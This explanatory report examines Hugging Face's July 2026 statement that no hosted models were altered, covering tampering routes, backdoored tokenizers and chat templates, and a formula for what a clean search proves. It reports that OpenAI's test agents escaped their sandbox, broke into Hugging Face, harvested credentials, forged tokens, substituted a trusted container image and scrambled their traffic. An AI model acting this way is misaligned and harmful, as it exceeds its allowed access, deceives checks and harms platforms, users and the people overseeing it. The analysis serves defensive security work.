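# How much to trust a platform's claim that no hosted models were altered

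## What a model platform stores and what counts as altering it

After a break-in, a platform that hosts AI models may announce that no hosted models were altered. How much the people who download those models should trust the announcement depends first on what "altered" means, because several different events can put a changed model on a user's machine. The platform may have good evidence that one of these did not happen and no evidence about another.

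A model platform is a service where people publish and download AI models, much as programmers share code on GitHub. The best known, Hugging Face, hosts nearly three million public model repositories, according to ControlPlane's *Tampered Tokenizers*. In July 2026 an intruder got into part of the company's production systems. Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models" in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Few people who use a hosted model look at its files. They put the model's name in a line of code, and a software library downloads whatever the platform stores under that name.

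### What a repository contains

Each model has a repository, a folder of files with a record of every change to them. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Weights come in several formats, and the format affects security. Older files made with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, use Python's "pickle" format, which can carry instructions that run when somebody opens the file. Hugging Face designed a replacement, Safetensors, which PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes as a simple header followed by raw numbers, with nothing executable.

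A usable model needs more than its weights. A configuration file records the architecture, which the loading software uses to arrange the weights. Because a language model works only on integers, a tokenizer file maps pieces of input text to integers and the model's output back to text. A chat template formats the developer's instructions and the conversation so far as a single string, which the tokenizer then converts. Some repositories also include Python code, which is supposed to run on the user's machine only if the user has turned on the `trust_remote_code` setting. All of these files are artifacts of the model.

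An attacker can make a model dangerous to load without altering its weights. Pluto Security, a research firm, found this year that a single malicious field in a configuration file could compromise the computer that loaded the model, even with `trust_remote_code` off. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in March in version 5.3.0 of Transformers, its library for loading models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September CERT/CC (2026), a vulnerability coordination centre in the United States, published a notice about a function that loads custom code from model repositories, and advised that such software check for the user's permission before it fetches anything. The tokenizer is also vulnerable. NVIDIA points out that developers often retrain a model's weights but usually leave its tokenizer alone, and that the tokenizer, unlike the weights, is plain text that a person can read and edit.

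Whether these files are separate also depends on the format. GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, stores the architecture settings, tokenizer and chat template in the same file as the weights (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026).

### Hashes, revisions and tokens

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, which Hugging Face uses for large files, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing one bit of a hundred-gigabyte file gives a different one. So for practical purposes, matching hashes mean that two files are identical. Different hashes show that the files differ but not by how much, which could be a stray space or the entire contents.

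Hugging Face keeps its repositories in Git, the standard tool programmers use to track versions of their work. Each saved state, or revision, has a commit identifier, which is a hash computed from the files and the previous revision's identifier. In practice, this means nobody can change an old revision without changing its identifier. For a large file, Git records only a small pointer containing the file's SHA-256 hash, which fixes what the file's bytes should be. The bytes themselves are kept in a separate storage system.

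Only the full commit identifier always refers to the same revision, but it is long, so people mostly use branch or tag names that point to it. A branch, such as the default "main", moves to the new revision whenever someone saves one. A tag such as "v1.0" marks one revision, but Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* describes commands that let owners create and delete tags, so the same tag may later mark a different revision.

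Changing a repository requires write access. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, only the owner of a personal repository has it, while organisations give it to members. Software proves it has write access with an access token, a secret string used in place of a password. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes a "read" token, a "write" token that covers every repository its owner may write to, including an organisation's, and a "fine-grained" token that the owner can restrict to a specific model. A token works for whoever holds it, so Hugging Face lets anyone who finds someone else's leaked token cancel it, even without rights over the account.

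### One download, step by step

Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* shows a user requesting the file `config.json` from `lysandre/arxiv-nlp`, where `lysandre` is the account and `arxiv-nlp` is the repository.

The user has given no revision, so the library fills in "main". The platform looks up the account and the repository. If the owner has moved the repository, the platform redirects the request to the new name. It then looks up which commit "main" points to at that moment. According to Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*, the response can include the commit identifier, a label for the version of the file, the file's size and an address to download it from. For files larger than a few megabytes, that address can belong to a content delivery network, a set of servers that keep copies near users.

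Xet, Hugging Face's newer storage system, adds another lookup. It splits each file into chunks that are never supposed to change. The user's software sends the file's SHA-256 to the platform, receives an ordered list of chunks, fetches them and joins them. The library then writes the result to a local folder whose name includes the commit identifier.

When a user requests a model by name, the platform looks up the repository for that name, the commit for that repository, the hash for that commit, and the list of chunks for that hash. The platform keeps all of these tables, and a false entry in any of them could change what the user receives. A user who pins a revision, by giving the full commit identifier instead of accepting "main", no longer relies on the platform to choose the commit but still depends on the other lookups.

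### A definition of "altered"

A definition that covered only stored files would leave out most of that path. It is better to start from the request:

A hosted model counts as altered if the platform answers, or would answer, some request with bytes that the model's publisher did not approve for that request.

A request consists of a name, a revision (or the default) and a file, which can be any artifact. The publisher is whoever controlled the name at the start of the period the platform's statement covers. Approval means that the publisher either uploaded the bytes or accepted someone else's change based on an accurate description of it.

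The phrase "for that request" means the definition covers old revisions served as current ones. Suppose an intruder moves "main" back to a two-year-old revision with a known flaw. The model counts as altered because the publisher once approved every byte of that revision, but not as the current version. The definition doesn't depend on harm. An unapproved change counts even if it has no effect, and a model that was malicious when its publisher uploaded it has not been altered.

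### Five events that fit the definition

The most literal alteration is to overwrite the stored bytes without changing the version history. The repository's page would still show the same commits and dates, because the history holds only a pointer to the bytes. Writing to storage ordinarily requires a Xet write token, which Hugging Face issues only to someone who already has write access to the repository and branch in question. An intruder with the storage system's own credentials might not need that permission. To detect the change, an investigator would have to recompute the hashes of the stored bytes and compare them with earlier ones.

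Someone with a stolen user token can push a new revision without breaking into the platform, and the history will show it openly under the victim's name. The platform's software treats such a push as an authorised change, so even a thorough search of the platform's own servers for intruders could miss it. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in December 2023 Lasso Security found exposed tokens for more than 600 accounts, including some owned by Google, Meta and Microsoft. Someone who copies tokens during a breach can also use them weeks after the platform has published its findings, if nobody has cancelled them. Users who pinned an earlier revision would notice nothing, while users of "main" would get the new files at their next download.

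The platform's own automated services can also push changes. The best-documented example is a bot that Hugging Face ran to move people off pickle files. It converted PyTorch weights to Safetensors and offered the result to the publisher as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or decline. Anyone could submit any public repository for conversion. In February 2024, *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, by the security company HiddenLayer, showed that a malicious file could run code inside the conversion service when the service opened it. HiddenLayer concluded that an attacker could steal the bot's token and send proposals under the bot's official name to any repository, or stay inside the service and tamper with each model that others submitted.

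HiddenLayer demonstrated some of this and inferred the rest. It got a crafted model through the live service, which then opened a pull request. It used its own imitation of the service to test whether changes would persist between users, and it did not take the real token. It found no tampered model. It did establish that the bot had wide reach. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and those of Google's and Microsoft's twenty most popular models that had accepted a change from it were downloaded 16.3 million times in one month. The owners of one Google repository had never accepted a proposal other than the bot's, and had turned down an edit to the README.

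Hugging Face has since changed the converter. As of March 2026, the code opens PyTorch files in a mode meant to load data and block arbitrary code, which addresses the flaw that HiddenLayer used. It also reloads each converted file and stops if any array of numbers differs from the original. That comparison is a good safeguard against mistakes but would be a weak one against an intruder already inside the service, since HiddenLayer's file was able to switch off a different check, on file size, while the converter was running.

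The definition includes the words "on a true description" because of the bot. If a Google engineer had accepted a poisoned conversion, Git would have recorded the approval as a normal merge involving a legitimate bot and a legitimate owner, even though the engineer had agreed to a change of format and received a different model.

An intruder can also leave every file unchanged and point a name at different content, either by moving "main" to an older revision or by changing where a redirect leads. Someone can also do this without breaking in. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Hugging Face let anyone register the names of deleted accounts. If the old owner had deleted everything, requests for its models failed until someone took the name and uploaded a model under the old title. The outcome was worse if the owner had first transferred its models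 to another account, because old requests kept working through the redirect and nobody had reason to update their code. A new registration of the old name then overrode the redirect.

Unit 42 tested this on two commercial services that offer Hugging Face models to their own customers, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. It found models listed on each service whose original accounts no longer existed, registered one of the abandoned names, and uploaded a model that gave the researchers access to the machine that ran it. They then removed the malicious content. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models by names that could be reused in the same way. Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 considers the general risk unresolved and recommends pinning models to a specific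 revision. Ordinary software hosting has a related weakness. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* warns owners that reusing a renamed repository's old name will break its redirects.

In the remaining case, different users receive different files. A platform answers each request separately and can often tell which account sent it. An intruder who controlled those responses could send an altered file to one company and the original to everyone else, including the investigators. The stored bytes, hashes and history would be unchanged, so inspecting them would not reveal the alteration. Investigators would have to compare the files that separate users received.

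A milder version depends only on timing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports a flaw that the security firm Zafran found in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. During a download, the library made two requests about 0.3 seconds apart and ran its safety check only on the response to the first. If the repository changed in between, the user could run unchecked code. Zafran noted that someone who briefly pushed a malicious configuration to a popular repository and then reverted it would catch some users by chance. Hugging Face patched the flaw in May. In this case, the version history would at least contain both revisions, so an investigator who read all of it could find the change.

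### Where the definition is hard to apply

Converting a model from a PyTorch file to a Safetensors file changes the file's hash, because the layout differs, but keeps the weights' values the same. If the publisher made or accepted the conversion, it doesn't count as an alteration, and "no hosted models were altered" remains true. The statement is false if an intruder replaced the file, even though the model behaves as it did before. This strict reading makes sense because nobody knows that such a swap is harmless until they have compared the weights, and a platform that has compared them can report the result.

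Hugging Face tells publishers, in the text attached to each conversion, that the demonstration widget on the model's page will run on the converted file even if they never merge it. A bad conversion could thus change what visitors to the page see while a download from "main" stays clean. This is an alteration under the definition if a visit to the widget counts as a request for the model, and it seems odd to say that it does not.

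A changed tokenizer file with untouched weights is an easier case to decide, and a more important one. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, written for HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) reported that replacing a single text entry in the vocabulary of Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, gave an attacker control over part of its output. The model still predicted the same integers, but the edited file turned some of them into different text. In one demonstration, the web addresses the model wrote led through an attacker's server. In another, a request to list the files in a folder reached the computer as a command to delete one. A third edit added a hidden action that sent out passwords and keys every time the model used outside software.

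If someone edited a model's tokenizer but not its weights, the platform could truthfully say "No model weights were altered" but not "No hosted models were altered." A hurried reader could easily mistake one claim for the other. Whether the edit would change the hash of the weights file depends on the file format. In a Safetensors repository, the tokenizer is a separate file, so the hash would stay the same. In a GGUF repository, the tokenizer's vocabulary is in the same file as the weights, so the hash would change even though the weights had not.

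Someone can also distribute a poisoned copy of a model while the original stays clean. Many people run quantized models, which store the weights at lower precision so that they fit on smaller machines, and the person who quantizes a model is often not the person who trained it. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) described how someone could distribute a GGUF file with malicious instructions in its chat template. These instructions can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* reported tests on 18 models in which the trigger cut average factual accuracy from 90% to 15%. Without the trigger, the researchers could measure no difference from the clean version.

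If the poisoner uploads such a copy under a new name, "no hosted models were altered" is still true, because the original is intact and the copy contains what its publisher put there. The claim also holds for imitations. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* described a repository that copied the description of an OpenAI release almost word for word and installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. It had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, while OpenAI's repository remained unchanged.

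A real alteration can also survive in copies after the platform restores the original. Suppose an intruder changes a popular model's tokenizer on a Friday, someone publishes a quantized version on Saturday, and the platform restores the original on Sunday. The Saturday copy still has the bad tokenizer. Its publisher uploaded it in good faith, so by the definition nobody has altered the copy, and a search for altered repositories could miss it. Divyanshu notes that fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, leaves the vocabulary unchanged, so it does not fix the problem either. A platform that finds an alteration therefore also has to trace the models that others derived from the altered one while it was available.

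A platform and its users are most likely to disagree about whether a model was altered when a stranger registers the name of a deleted account. The platform can argue that no hosted model was altered, because its rules allowed the registration, the old files were already gone, and the new owner approved the new ones. Under the definition, the answer depends on when the stranger took the name. If it happened during the period the platform's statement covers, the statement is false, because the publisher at the start of that period never approved the new files. The statement is true if the stranger took the name before the period began, since the stranger was then already the publisher. In both cases, a developer whose program used the name before the stranger registered it now gets the stranger's model.

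## What Hugging Face claimed after its July 2026 breach

Hugging Face first described its breach on 16 July 2026, three days after cutting off the intruder. In one sentence, the company said that it had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" and that its software supply chain "was verified clean". Spaces are web applications that people host on the platform, often to demonstrate a model. By its supply chain, Hugging Face meant container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, and published packages, which are libraries that users install on their own machines. The company did not say what it would count as tampering with a model.

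"Verified clean" means that someone compared each listed image and package with what it should have been and found no mismatch. If nobody did this, the claim is false. "No evidence of tampering" describes what the company knew on 16 July. It would be true whether engineers had recomputed the hash of every model file on the platform or had only searched some logs, noticed nothing about models and never opened a model file. Its value depends on how thorough the search was, and Hugging Face did not describe the search.

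Hugging Face used the stronger phrase only for its software. There may be an innocent reason. The company builds its own images and packages, so it can list them and knows what each should contain, but other people build the models and change them for reasons it cannot know. Still, the company was not prepared to vouch for the models in the same way as its software.

Hugging Face also said in the disclosure that it had closed the holes the intruder came in through, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and tightened its controls. It had used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. None of these steps is a check of model files. The company advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. That review can help reveal altered models, because an owner can recognise a commit they never made,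 while the platform may see only a valid token.

Accounts of the breach soon dropped the distinction between the two claims. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company "hasn't seen evidence" of tampering with its models, datasets, Spaces or software supply chain, which understates the claim about software. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* overstated the claim about models: "No public models, datasets, or Spaces were tampered with." Someone who read only the SANS account would reasonably assume that Hugging Face had checked the models.

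### The timeline of 27 July

On 21 July OpenAI announced that a group of its own AI agents had carried out the intrusion while trying to solve a security test. Six days later Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a much longer reconstruction with times and commands. In the version that readers quoted at the time, Hugging Face wrote that the agents had accessed five datasets of benchmark solutions, and that "No other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected." noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, also lists customer-facing models as not affected.

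This claim goes further than the one of 16 July. Hugging Face dropped the words "no evidence", so it was now describing the models themselves rather than the results of a search. "Affected" is also broader than "tampered with". Hugging Face described the five datasets as accessed, and "no other" implies that it counted access alone as being affected. Read literally, the new statement means that the agents neither changed nor improperly read any other hosted model or dataset. Hugging Face also replaced "public, user-facing" with "customer-facing", and it is unclear whether the new phrase includes the private models that companies keep on the platform.

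Eleven more days of work could have justified a stronger claim, "not affected", if Hugging Face had used them to compare model files with earlier copies. Reading more of the log would have improved the search, but the conclusion would still be "no evidence".

The detailed summaries of the timeline describe several checks on things other than hosted models. noze reports a review of the commits, branches and workflows (automated instructions for building and testing code) in the company's source code. Hugging Face also compared the digests, or hashes, of container images and packages with the expected values. The agents had also got into the internal database of the dataset server, which prepares datasets for display on the site. According to *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by the security company Delinea, Hugging Face went through that database's audit log for the whole intrusion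 and found no write from the machines involved. noze's item-by-item account of the damage includes no comparable check for weights, tokenizers or any other file in a model repository.

Hugging Face later corrected the timeline, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a blog article, lists the changes. The company clarified that the whole campaign had lasted about four and a half days, of which about two and a half were inside its own systems. On 30 July it corrected its account of the third parties whose services the agents had used. It also cut back its claim that the five datasets held benchmark solutions to what it had observed, saying only that their names and files suggested a connection to the benchmarks. The article lists no similar correction restoring the words "no evidence" to the sentence about models.

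### What the agents could reach

OpenAI gave the fullest account of the agents' access in a technical report of 26 August. The company had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could attack software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI ran both as agents, which could use tools and take many steps without a person approving each one, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment to the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test, and compromised its production systems between 11 and 13 July.

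They ran code on 41 of the dataset server's production worker processes. They gained full control of at least one machine and administrator-equivalent access to one cluster, a group of machines managed as a unit. In another cluster, they started a program with access to the underlying machine. They got from the first worker to this point in less than 13 hours. Delinea, working from Hugging Face's timeline, describes wider access. It says they gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second and access to most of the others that accepted the same shared credential. OpenAI calls part of the access read-only. Whether models could have been altered depends less on the exact number of clusters than on whether any of them could write to the storage that holds model files, which OpenAI does not say.

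The agents also collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, source code and internal messaging. According to Delinea, they got 136 keys by reading a single stored object.

One was a pair of credentials for cloud storage. An agent told the others that the credentials worked and identified the storage area they opened. If that area held model files and the credentials allowed writing, an agent could have overwritten a model's stored bytes without changing its version history. OpenAI's account of the episode does not establish either condition.

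The other was a signing key, which Hugging Face's systems use to mark identity tokens as genuine, so anyone who holds it can produce valid tokens. According to Delinea, Hugging Face replaced the key and had seen the forged tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets. But OpenAI later reported that an agent had used a token forged with Hugging Face's signing material to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. The two reports are consistent if the agents controlled that account, or if the companies mean different kinds of token. Otherwise, Hugging Face had missed at least one use of the key. Neither report establishes whether a forged token would also have let an agent change someone's model.

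An agent could have changed a model more simply with an ordinary user's credentials. On 10 July, before any agent had run code on Hugging Face's machines, one found 14 user credentials in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts had write access, then posted the credentials where other agents could see them, on a message board the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI does not identify the accounts or say whether they owned any models, so they may have belonged to anyone from students with one test upload each to staff at an organisation whose models have millions of downloads.

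The agents wrote to the platform by publishing datasets, which they used to break in and to carry commands and results. One agent also "repurposed" a public dataset repository, in OpenAI's word, to hold private data it had taken. OpenAI does not say whose repository it was. If the agents had created it themselves, there was no tampering, but if it belonged to an uninvolved user, an agent tampered with a public dataset. In that case, Hugging Face's statement of 16 July could still have accurately reported what the company knew, but it could no longer be taken to mean that the datasets were intact. OpenAI's account of the intrusion describes no write to a model repository.

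### The deleted branch

OpenAI and Hugging Face seem to contradict each other on one point. OpenAI reports that on 13 July the agents used a stolen key to enter Hugging Face's source code, modified a private repository and opened a draft pull request. This triggered the repository's automated workflow, which ran a small piece of code that sent a network signal. The pull request was closed and its branch deleted, with no merge, release or deployment. Yet noze writes that Hugging Face's review "found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes". Taken literally, this conflicts with OpenAI's account, because a pull request needs a branch with a change on it.

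Other summaries of the same timeline add a qualification. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes the finding as no unauthorised change "that shipped", and Delinea writes that the agents' write access "produced no change that shipped". Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, also reports that the agents opened a pull request and that nothing shipped. The pull request appears earlier in noze's summary too. Hugging Face therefore knew about it and most likely meant that no unauthorised change had reached the software it releases, in which case the companies agree.

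The literal version could also be true in a narrow sense, since a deleted branch no longer appears in a list of the repository's branches. Similarly, if an intruder had swapped a model file on 12 July and restored the original the next day, an inspection of the stored files on 16 July would have missed the change.

### Reasons to believe the claim

The agents had little reason to alter a model. They were looking for solutions to a benchmark, which changing a model's weights would not have supplied. Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face engineers who wrote the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That fits Delinea's report that every destructive request the agents sent to Hugging Face's cloud provider carried a setting that checks whether a request would be allowed but does not carry it out.

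*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that some of Hugging Face's defences also held, refusing 84 operations against stores of credentials and keys. According to Delinea, the agents breached only the dataset server's database. If so, they could not have redirected a model's name to a different revision by editing whatever database connects the two.

What the agents did inside OpenAI weakens the argument from motive. Beginning on 9 July, they exploited a flaw in the internal service that supplied software to the test environment, so that a request for a trusted container image could return one that an agent controlled. The substitute had the same name but different contents, and a hosted model changed in that way would count as altered. The agent was trying to get the machine it was supposed to attack to run the substitute, which would have let the agent complete the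 test. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. In a separate case, a GPT-5.6 agent used exposed credentials to add a new label to an existing repository of container images on another company's platform.

So these agents were willing to replace trusted files when they expected it to help. Tampering with models is unlikely because it would probably not have helped them. That argument is strong for the weights of a popular chatbot, but weaker for a file that Hugging Face's own systems would open and process, because the agents had used such files, in datasets, to break in.

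The other main reason for confidence is that Hugging Face obtained the agents' own logs, as Hatagale explains. After most break-ins, investigators have only the victim's records, which the intruder may have avoided or erased. These logs came from a computing environment that the agents had hijacked on Modal, a cloud service, and used as their base. Hugging Face used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Such logs can show failed attempts as well as successful ones, including attempts that left no trace on Hugging Face's machines. If an agent working from that base had overwritten a model, the command would probably be in the logs. OpenAI also did its own investigation, and its account of the intrusion includes writes to datasets and source code but none to a model.

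### What the log could have missed

Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions, but the total is unknown. The log also comes from only one base, while the agents had several ways to reach the platform. OpenAI describes separate test runs that shared Hugging Face credentials over the message board. One run used a credential through a public website-screenshot service, and another agent downloaded a private file through OpenAI's own software server. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports at least 1,200 agents. Any agent that picked up one of the 14 user credentials could have pushed a change to a model without going through the hijacked base. Hugging Face would then have had to find the push in its own records, among ordinary user activity.

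Investigators can also recover an action without understanding it. The agents split up, scrambled and compressed much of the data they passed around. According to noze, Hugging Face found only 25% of the stolen secrets when it first searched the log. It found the rest in the same data after working out the scrambling key, which, Hatagale notes, the agents had leaked in their own logs. Most of the secrets found in the second search were identity tokens and platform tokens, which can let someone act as a user or a service.

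The log is also limited by its dates. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July, but OpenAI's agents had already used other people's accounts on the platform in May. According to OpenAI, an agent working on an unrelated task used an exposed user token on 13 May to look for a file. On 26 May, other agents found six more exposed tokens, used them in requests to create a repository, and set up a Space to relay web traffic. In September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reported that the agents had also been probing the site for vulnerabilities. Cross credits the discovery to an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, who found two compromised accounts and signs that the agents had mapped part of Hugging Face's network.

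OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the May activity with the July breach. Even if the two are unrelated, a finding about July does not rule out that someone changed a model in May, and a copy of a model saved in June may not predate all of the agents' activity.

Some credentials may also have still worked after the intrusion ended. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face cut off access, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI does not say how many others there were or whether they still worked.

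Outsiders have examined parts of the incident, but neither company describes any of their work as an audit of hosted model files. Hugging Face brought in forensic specialists, and OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike validate its key findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered the agents' conduct and drew on six days of work at OpenAI. Shortly after the timeline came out, noze still listed independent forensic confirmation of Hugging Face's account as an open question.

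The main claims, with the evidence given for each, are as follows.

| Claim | Stated evidence | What remains unstated |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence of tampering with public models (Hugging Face, 16 July) | Analysis of more than 17,000 logged actions | Whether anyone compared model files with earlier copies |
| Customer-facing models not affected (Hugging Face, 27 July, as summarised by noze) | A fuller reconstruction of about 17,600 recovered actions | What justified dropping "no evidence", and whether the claim covers private models |
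| No evidence of tampering with public datasets (Hugging Face, 16 July) | The same log analysis | Who owned the public dataset repository that an agent "repurposed" |
| Container images and packages verified clean (Hugging Face, 16 July) | Digests matched the expected values | Where Hugging Face kept the expected values, and whether the agents could have changed them |
| No unauthorised source-code change shipped (Hugging Face, 27 July, as summarised by Delinea) | Review of commits, branches and workflows; OpenAI also reports no merge or release | Whether the review covered deleted branches in every repository |
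| Dataset server's database read but not changed (Hugging Face, 27 July, as summarised by Delinea) | No writes in the audit log from the machines involved | Whether the agents also reached the database from elsewhere |
| Forged tokens seen reading only the agents' own datasets (Hugging Face, 27 July, as summarised by Delinea) | Hugging Face's observation of how the agents used the tokens | How this fits with the 731 MB download that OpenAI reports, and whether the tokens allowed writing |
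| Agents held 14 user credentials with write access (OpenAI, 26 August) | An agent tested the accounts | Which models the accounts could change, and whether anyone reviewed those models |

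## How much a search that finds nothing proves

A user who reads that Hugging Face found "no evidence of tampering" wants to know whether the models are intact. To get from one to the other, the user has to accept five further claims:

1. Any change would have left a trace.
2. The trace still existed when investigators looked.
3. They looked everywhere it could have been.
4. They would have recognised it.
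5. The company told the public what they found.

If all five are true, a search that finds nothing proves that nobody altered a model, but if any of them is false, a platform can issue an honest-sounding report that it found nothing even though someone altered a model.

### Where the argument can fail

Whether a change leaves a trace depends mostly on whether it lasts. If an intruder swaps a file and then restores it, the file shows no sign of the swap afterwards, and an altered copy sent to a single customer may never be saved in the platform's storage. The only trace may then be a line in an access log, if the platform keeps logs that detailed, or a bad copy on the customer's own machine. But if a change stays in place, the altered file is itself evidence, which an intruder can't remove without undoing the change. A search that finds nothing is therefore good evidence about the models a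 platform serves today, but much weaker evidence about what it served during the breach.

Logs may be missing because intruders or defenders deleted them. noze lists "cleanup" among the agents' work on 13 July, their last day, without saying what they cleaned up. GitHub's *npm security update* (2022) reports that GitHub found passwords and access tokens in the internal logs of npm, its registry of downloadable JavaScript packages, and purged every affected log. That was sensible, but anyone who later investigated an earlier intrusion would not have had those logs. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines, which destroys any evidence on their disks unless somebody copies it first. The best reason to trust a search despite missing logs is that systems usually record an action in more than one place, and an intruder has to find every record to hide the action. The agents' own logs survived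 on an outside cloud service.

The scope of the search is a bigger problem. A complete search would cover every file in every revision that people still download, across about three million models. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls the company's findings "bounded", and gives the example that the company found no database write from the machines it examined. That finding does not cover the machines it did not examine, and noze reports that the agents could reach 181 devices on the company's private network.

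Investigators don't need to check the files if the storage system would have refused a write from every machine and credential the agents held. But this holds only if the permissions are what the company believes them to be, and in July they were not. According to noze, the agents gained administrator rights over several clusters because an old configuration error had given a shared account far too much power. An engineer relying on the intended permissions the day before would have wrongly ruled out what happened on 11 July.

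Recognition is the hardest of the five to defend, because a valid credential makes a malicious change look like ordinary work. Even the intrusion was hard to see while it was happening. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts, but nobody connected them or gave them enough priority. Hugging Face later had AI agents read the recovered log, partly, it said, to "separate genuine impact from decoy activity". It gave no error rate for this. If the AI had mistaken a real alteration for a decoy, the alteration could have been left out of the findings.

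A change made with a valid credential can still be detected. GitHub (2021) described intruders who had taken over the accounts behind the npm packages ua-parser-js, coa and rc and inserted malicious code. GitHub had detected and responded to recent takeovers of popular packages in as little as ten minutes. That is encouraging for code, which people and scanners can read. Nobody can read changed weights in the same way, and a test of the model's behaviour may miss a backdoor unless one of the test prompts happens to contain its trigger.

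Hugging Face also had a financial interest in finding no altered models. More than 200,000 companies use the platform, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. In that announcement, made on 3 September, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face had first disclosed the breach seven weeks earlier. Whether or not the two companies were already in talks in July, a finding that someone had poisoned a popular model would have been very expensive for Hugging Face.

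An outright lie seems unlikely. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists. OpenAI had its own records of what the agents did, and any user with an old copy of a model could have exposed a false statement about that model. Hugging Face also published embarrassing facts, including the missed alerts and the configuration error. A company can truthfully report "no evidence" however little it checks, so the more realistic worry is that commercial interest affects how hard it looks.

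### The formula

Suppose a thousand platforms suffer the same kind of breach, and on twenty of them the intruder alters a model. The prior probability of alteration, p, is then 2%. Each platform runs a search with a detection power, d, of 50%, meaning it would find an existing alteration half the time. The searches find the alteration on ten of the twenty platforms and miss it on the other ten. They also find nothing on the 980 platforms with unaltered models. So 990 platforms announce a clean search, and ten of them, about 1%, have an altered model.

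In general, the probability that someone altered a model, given that the search found nothing, is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The numerator counts the alterations that the search misses, and the denominator adds the cases with no alteration. The formula assumes that investigators eventually dismiss any false alarm, so an intact platform always gets a clean result.

| Probability of alteration before the search | After a clean search, d = 5% | d = 50% | d = 95% |
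|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 29% | 18% | 2.1% |

A search that finds nothing barely changes the estimated risk of tampering if it had only a 5% chance of detecting it. With a 95% chance of detection, the same result reduces a 2% risk about twentyfold. A company could truthfully announce "no evidence of tampering" after either search. A statement like "we are highly confident" should change a reader's estimate only as far as it indicates how likely the search was to detect tampering. A description of the search is more useful than such assurances.

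d is the probability that the first four claims in the list are all true: an alteration would have left a trace, the trace would have survived, the search would have reached it, and someone would have recognised it. If each of these has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, d is about 66%. If three have a 90% chance and one has only 10%, d falls to about 7%. For example, analysing logs more carefully doesn't help if they never recorded the change.

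Doubts about the company's candour also lower d for the reader, but they matter less when the search is weak. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the company would disclose an alteration if it found one. After a search with 95% detection power, the reader's remaining risk rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. After a search with 5% detection power, it stays at about 1.9%, because the search was unlikely to find anything the company could conceal. Someone who distrusts Hugging Face's motives should therefore still ask first what it checked.

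A second search helps if it can find what the first one missed. Two searches that each have a 50% chance of detecting an alteration, and whose misses are unrelated, have a 75% chance together. If both find nothing, a 2% risk of alteration falls to about 0.5%. A second team reading the same incomplete log would add much less, because both teams would miss whatever the log left out.

A search is also more likely to catch some kinds of alteration than others. The log that Hugging Face recovered covers what the agents did from their base on Modal far better than what they did from elsewhere. Suppose the search would catch 90% of changes made from the base and 10% of all others. If the agents were equally likely to have used either route, the overall chance of detection, d, is 50%. These numbers are guesses, but the log alone seems unlikely to support a figure as high as 95%.

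A platform could measure d by making a hundred harmless alterations of different kinds in a test copy of its systems and counting how many its investigators find without being told where to look. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no such test.

### What motive and access do to the prior

The 2% is also only an illustration. The agents held 14 user credentials with write access, so the chance that they had write access to at least one model that mattered to someone was not negligible. It might have been 40%. Given that they were trying to cheat on a benchmark, the chance that they would have used that access to alter a model might have been 5%. Together, these estimates give a 2% chance that they altered one.

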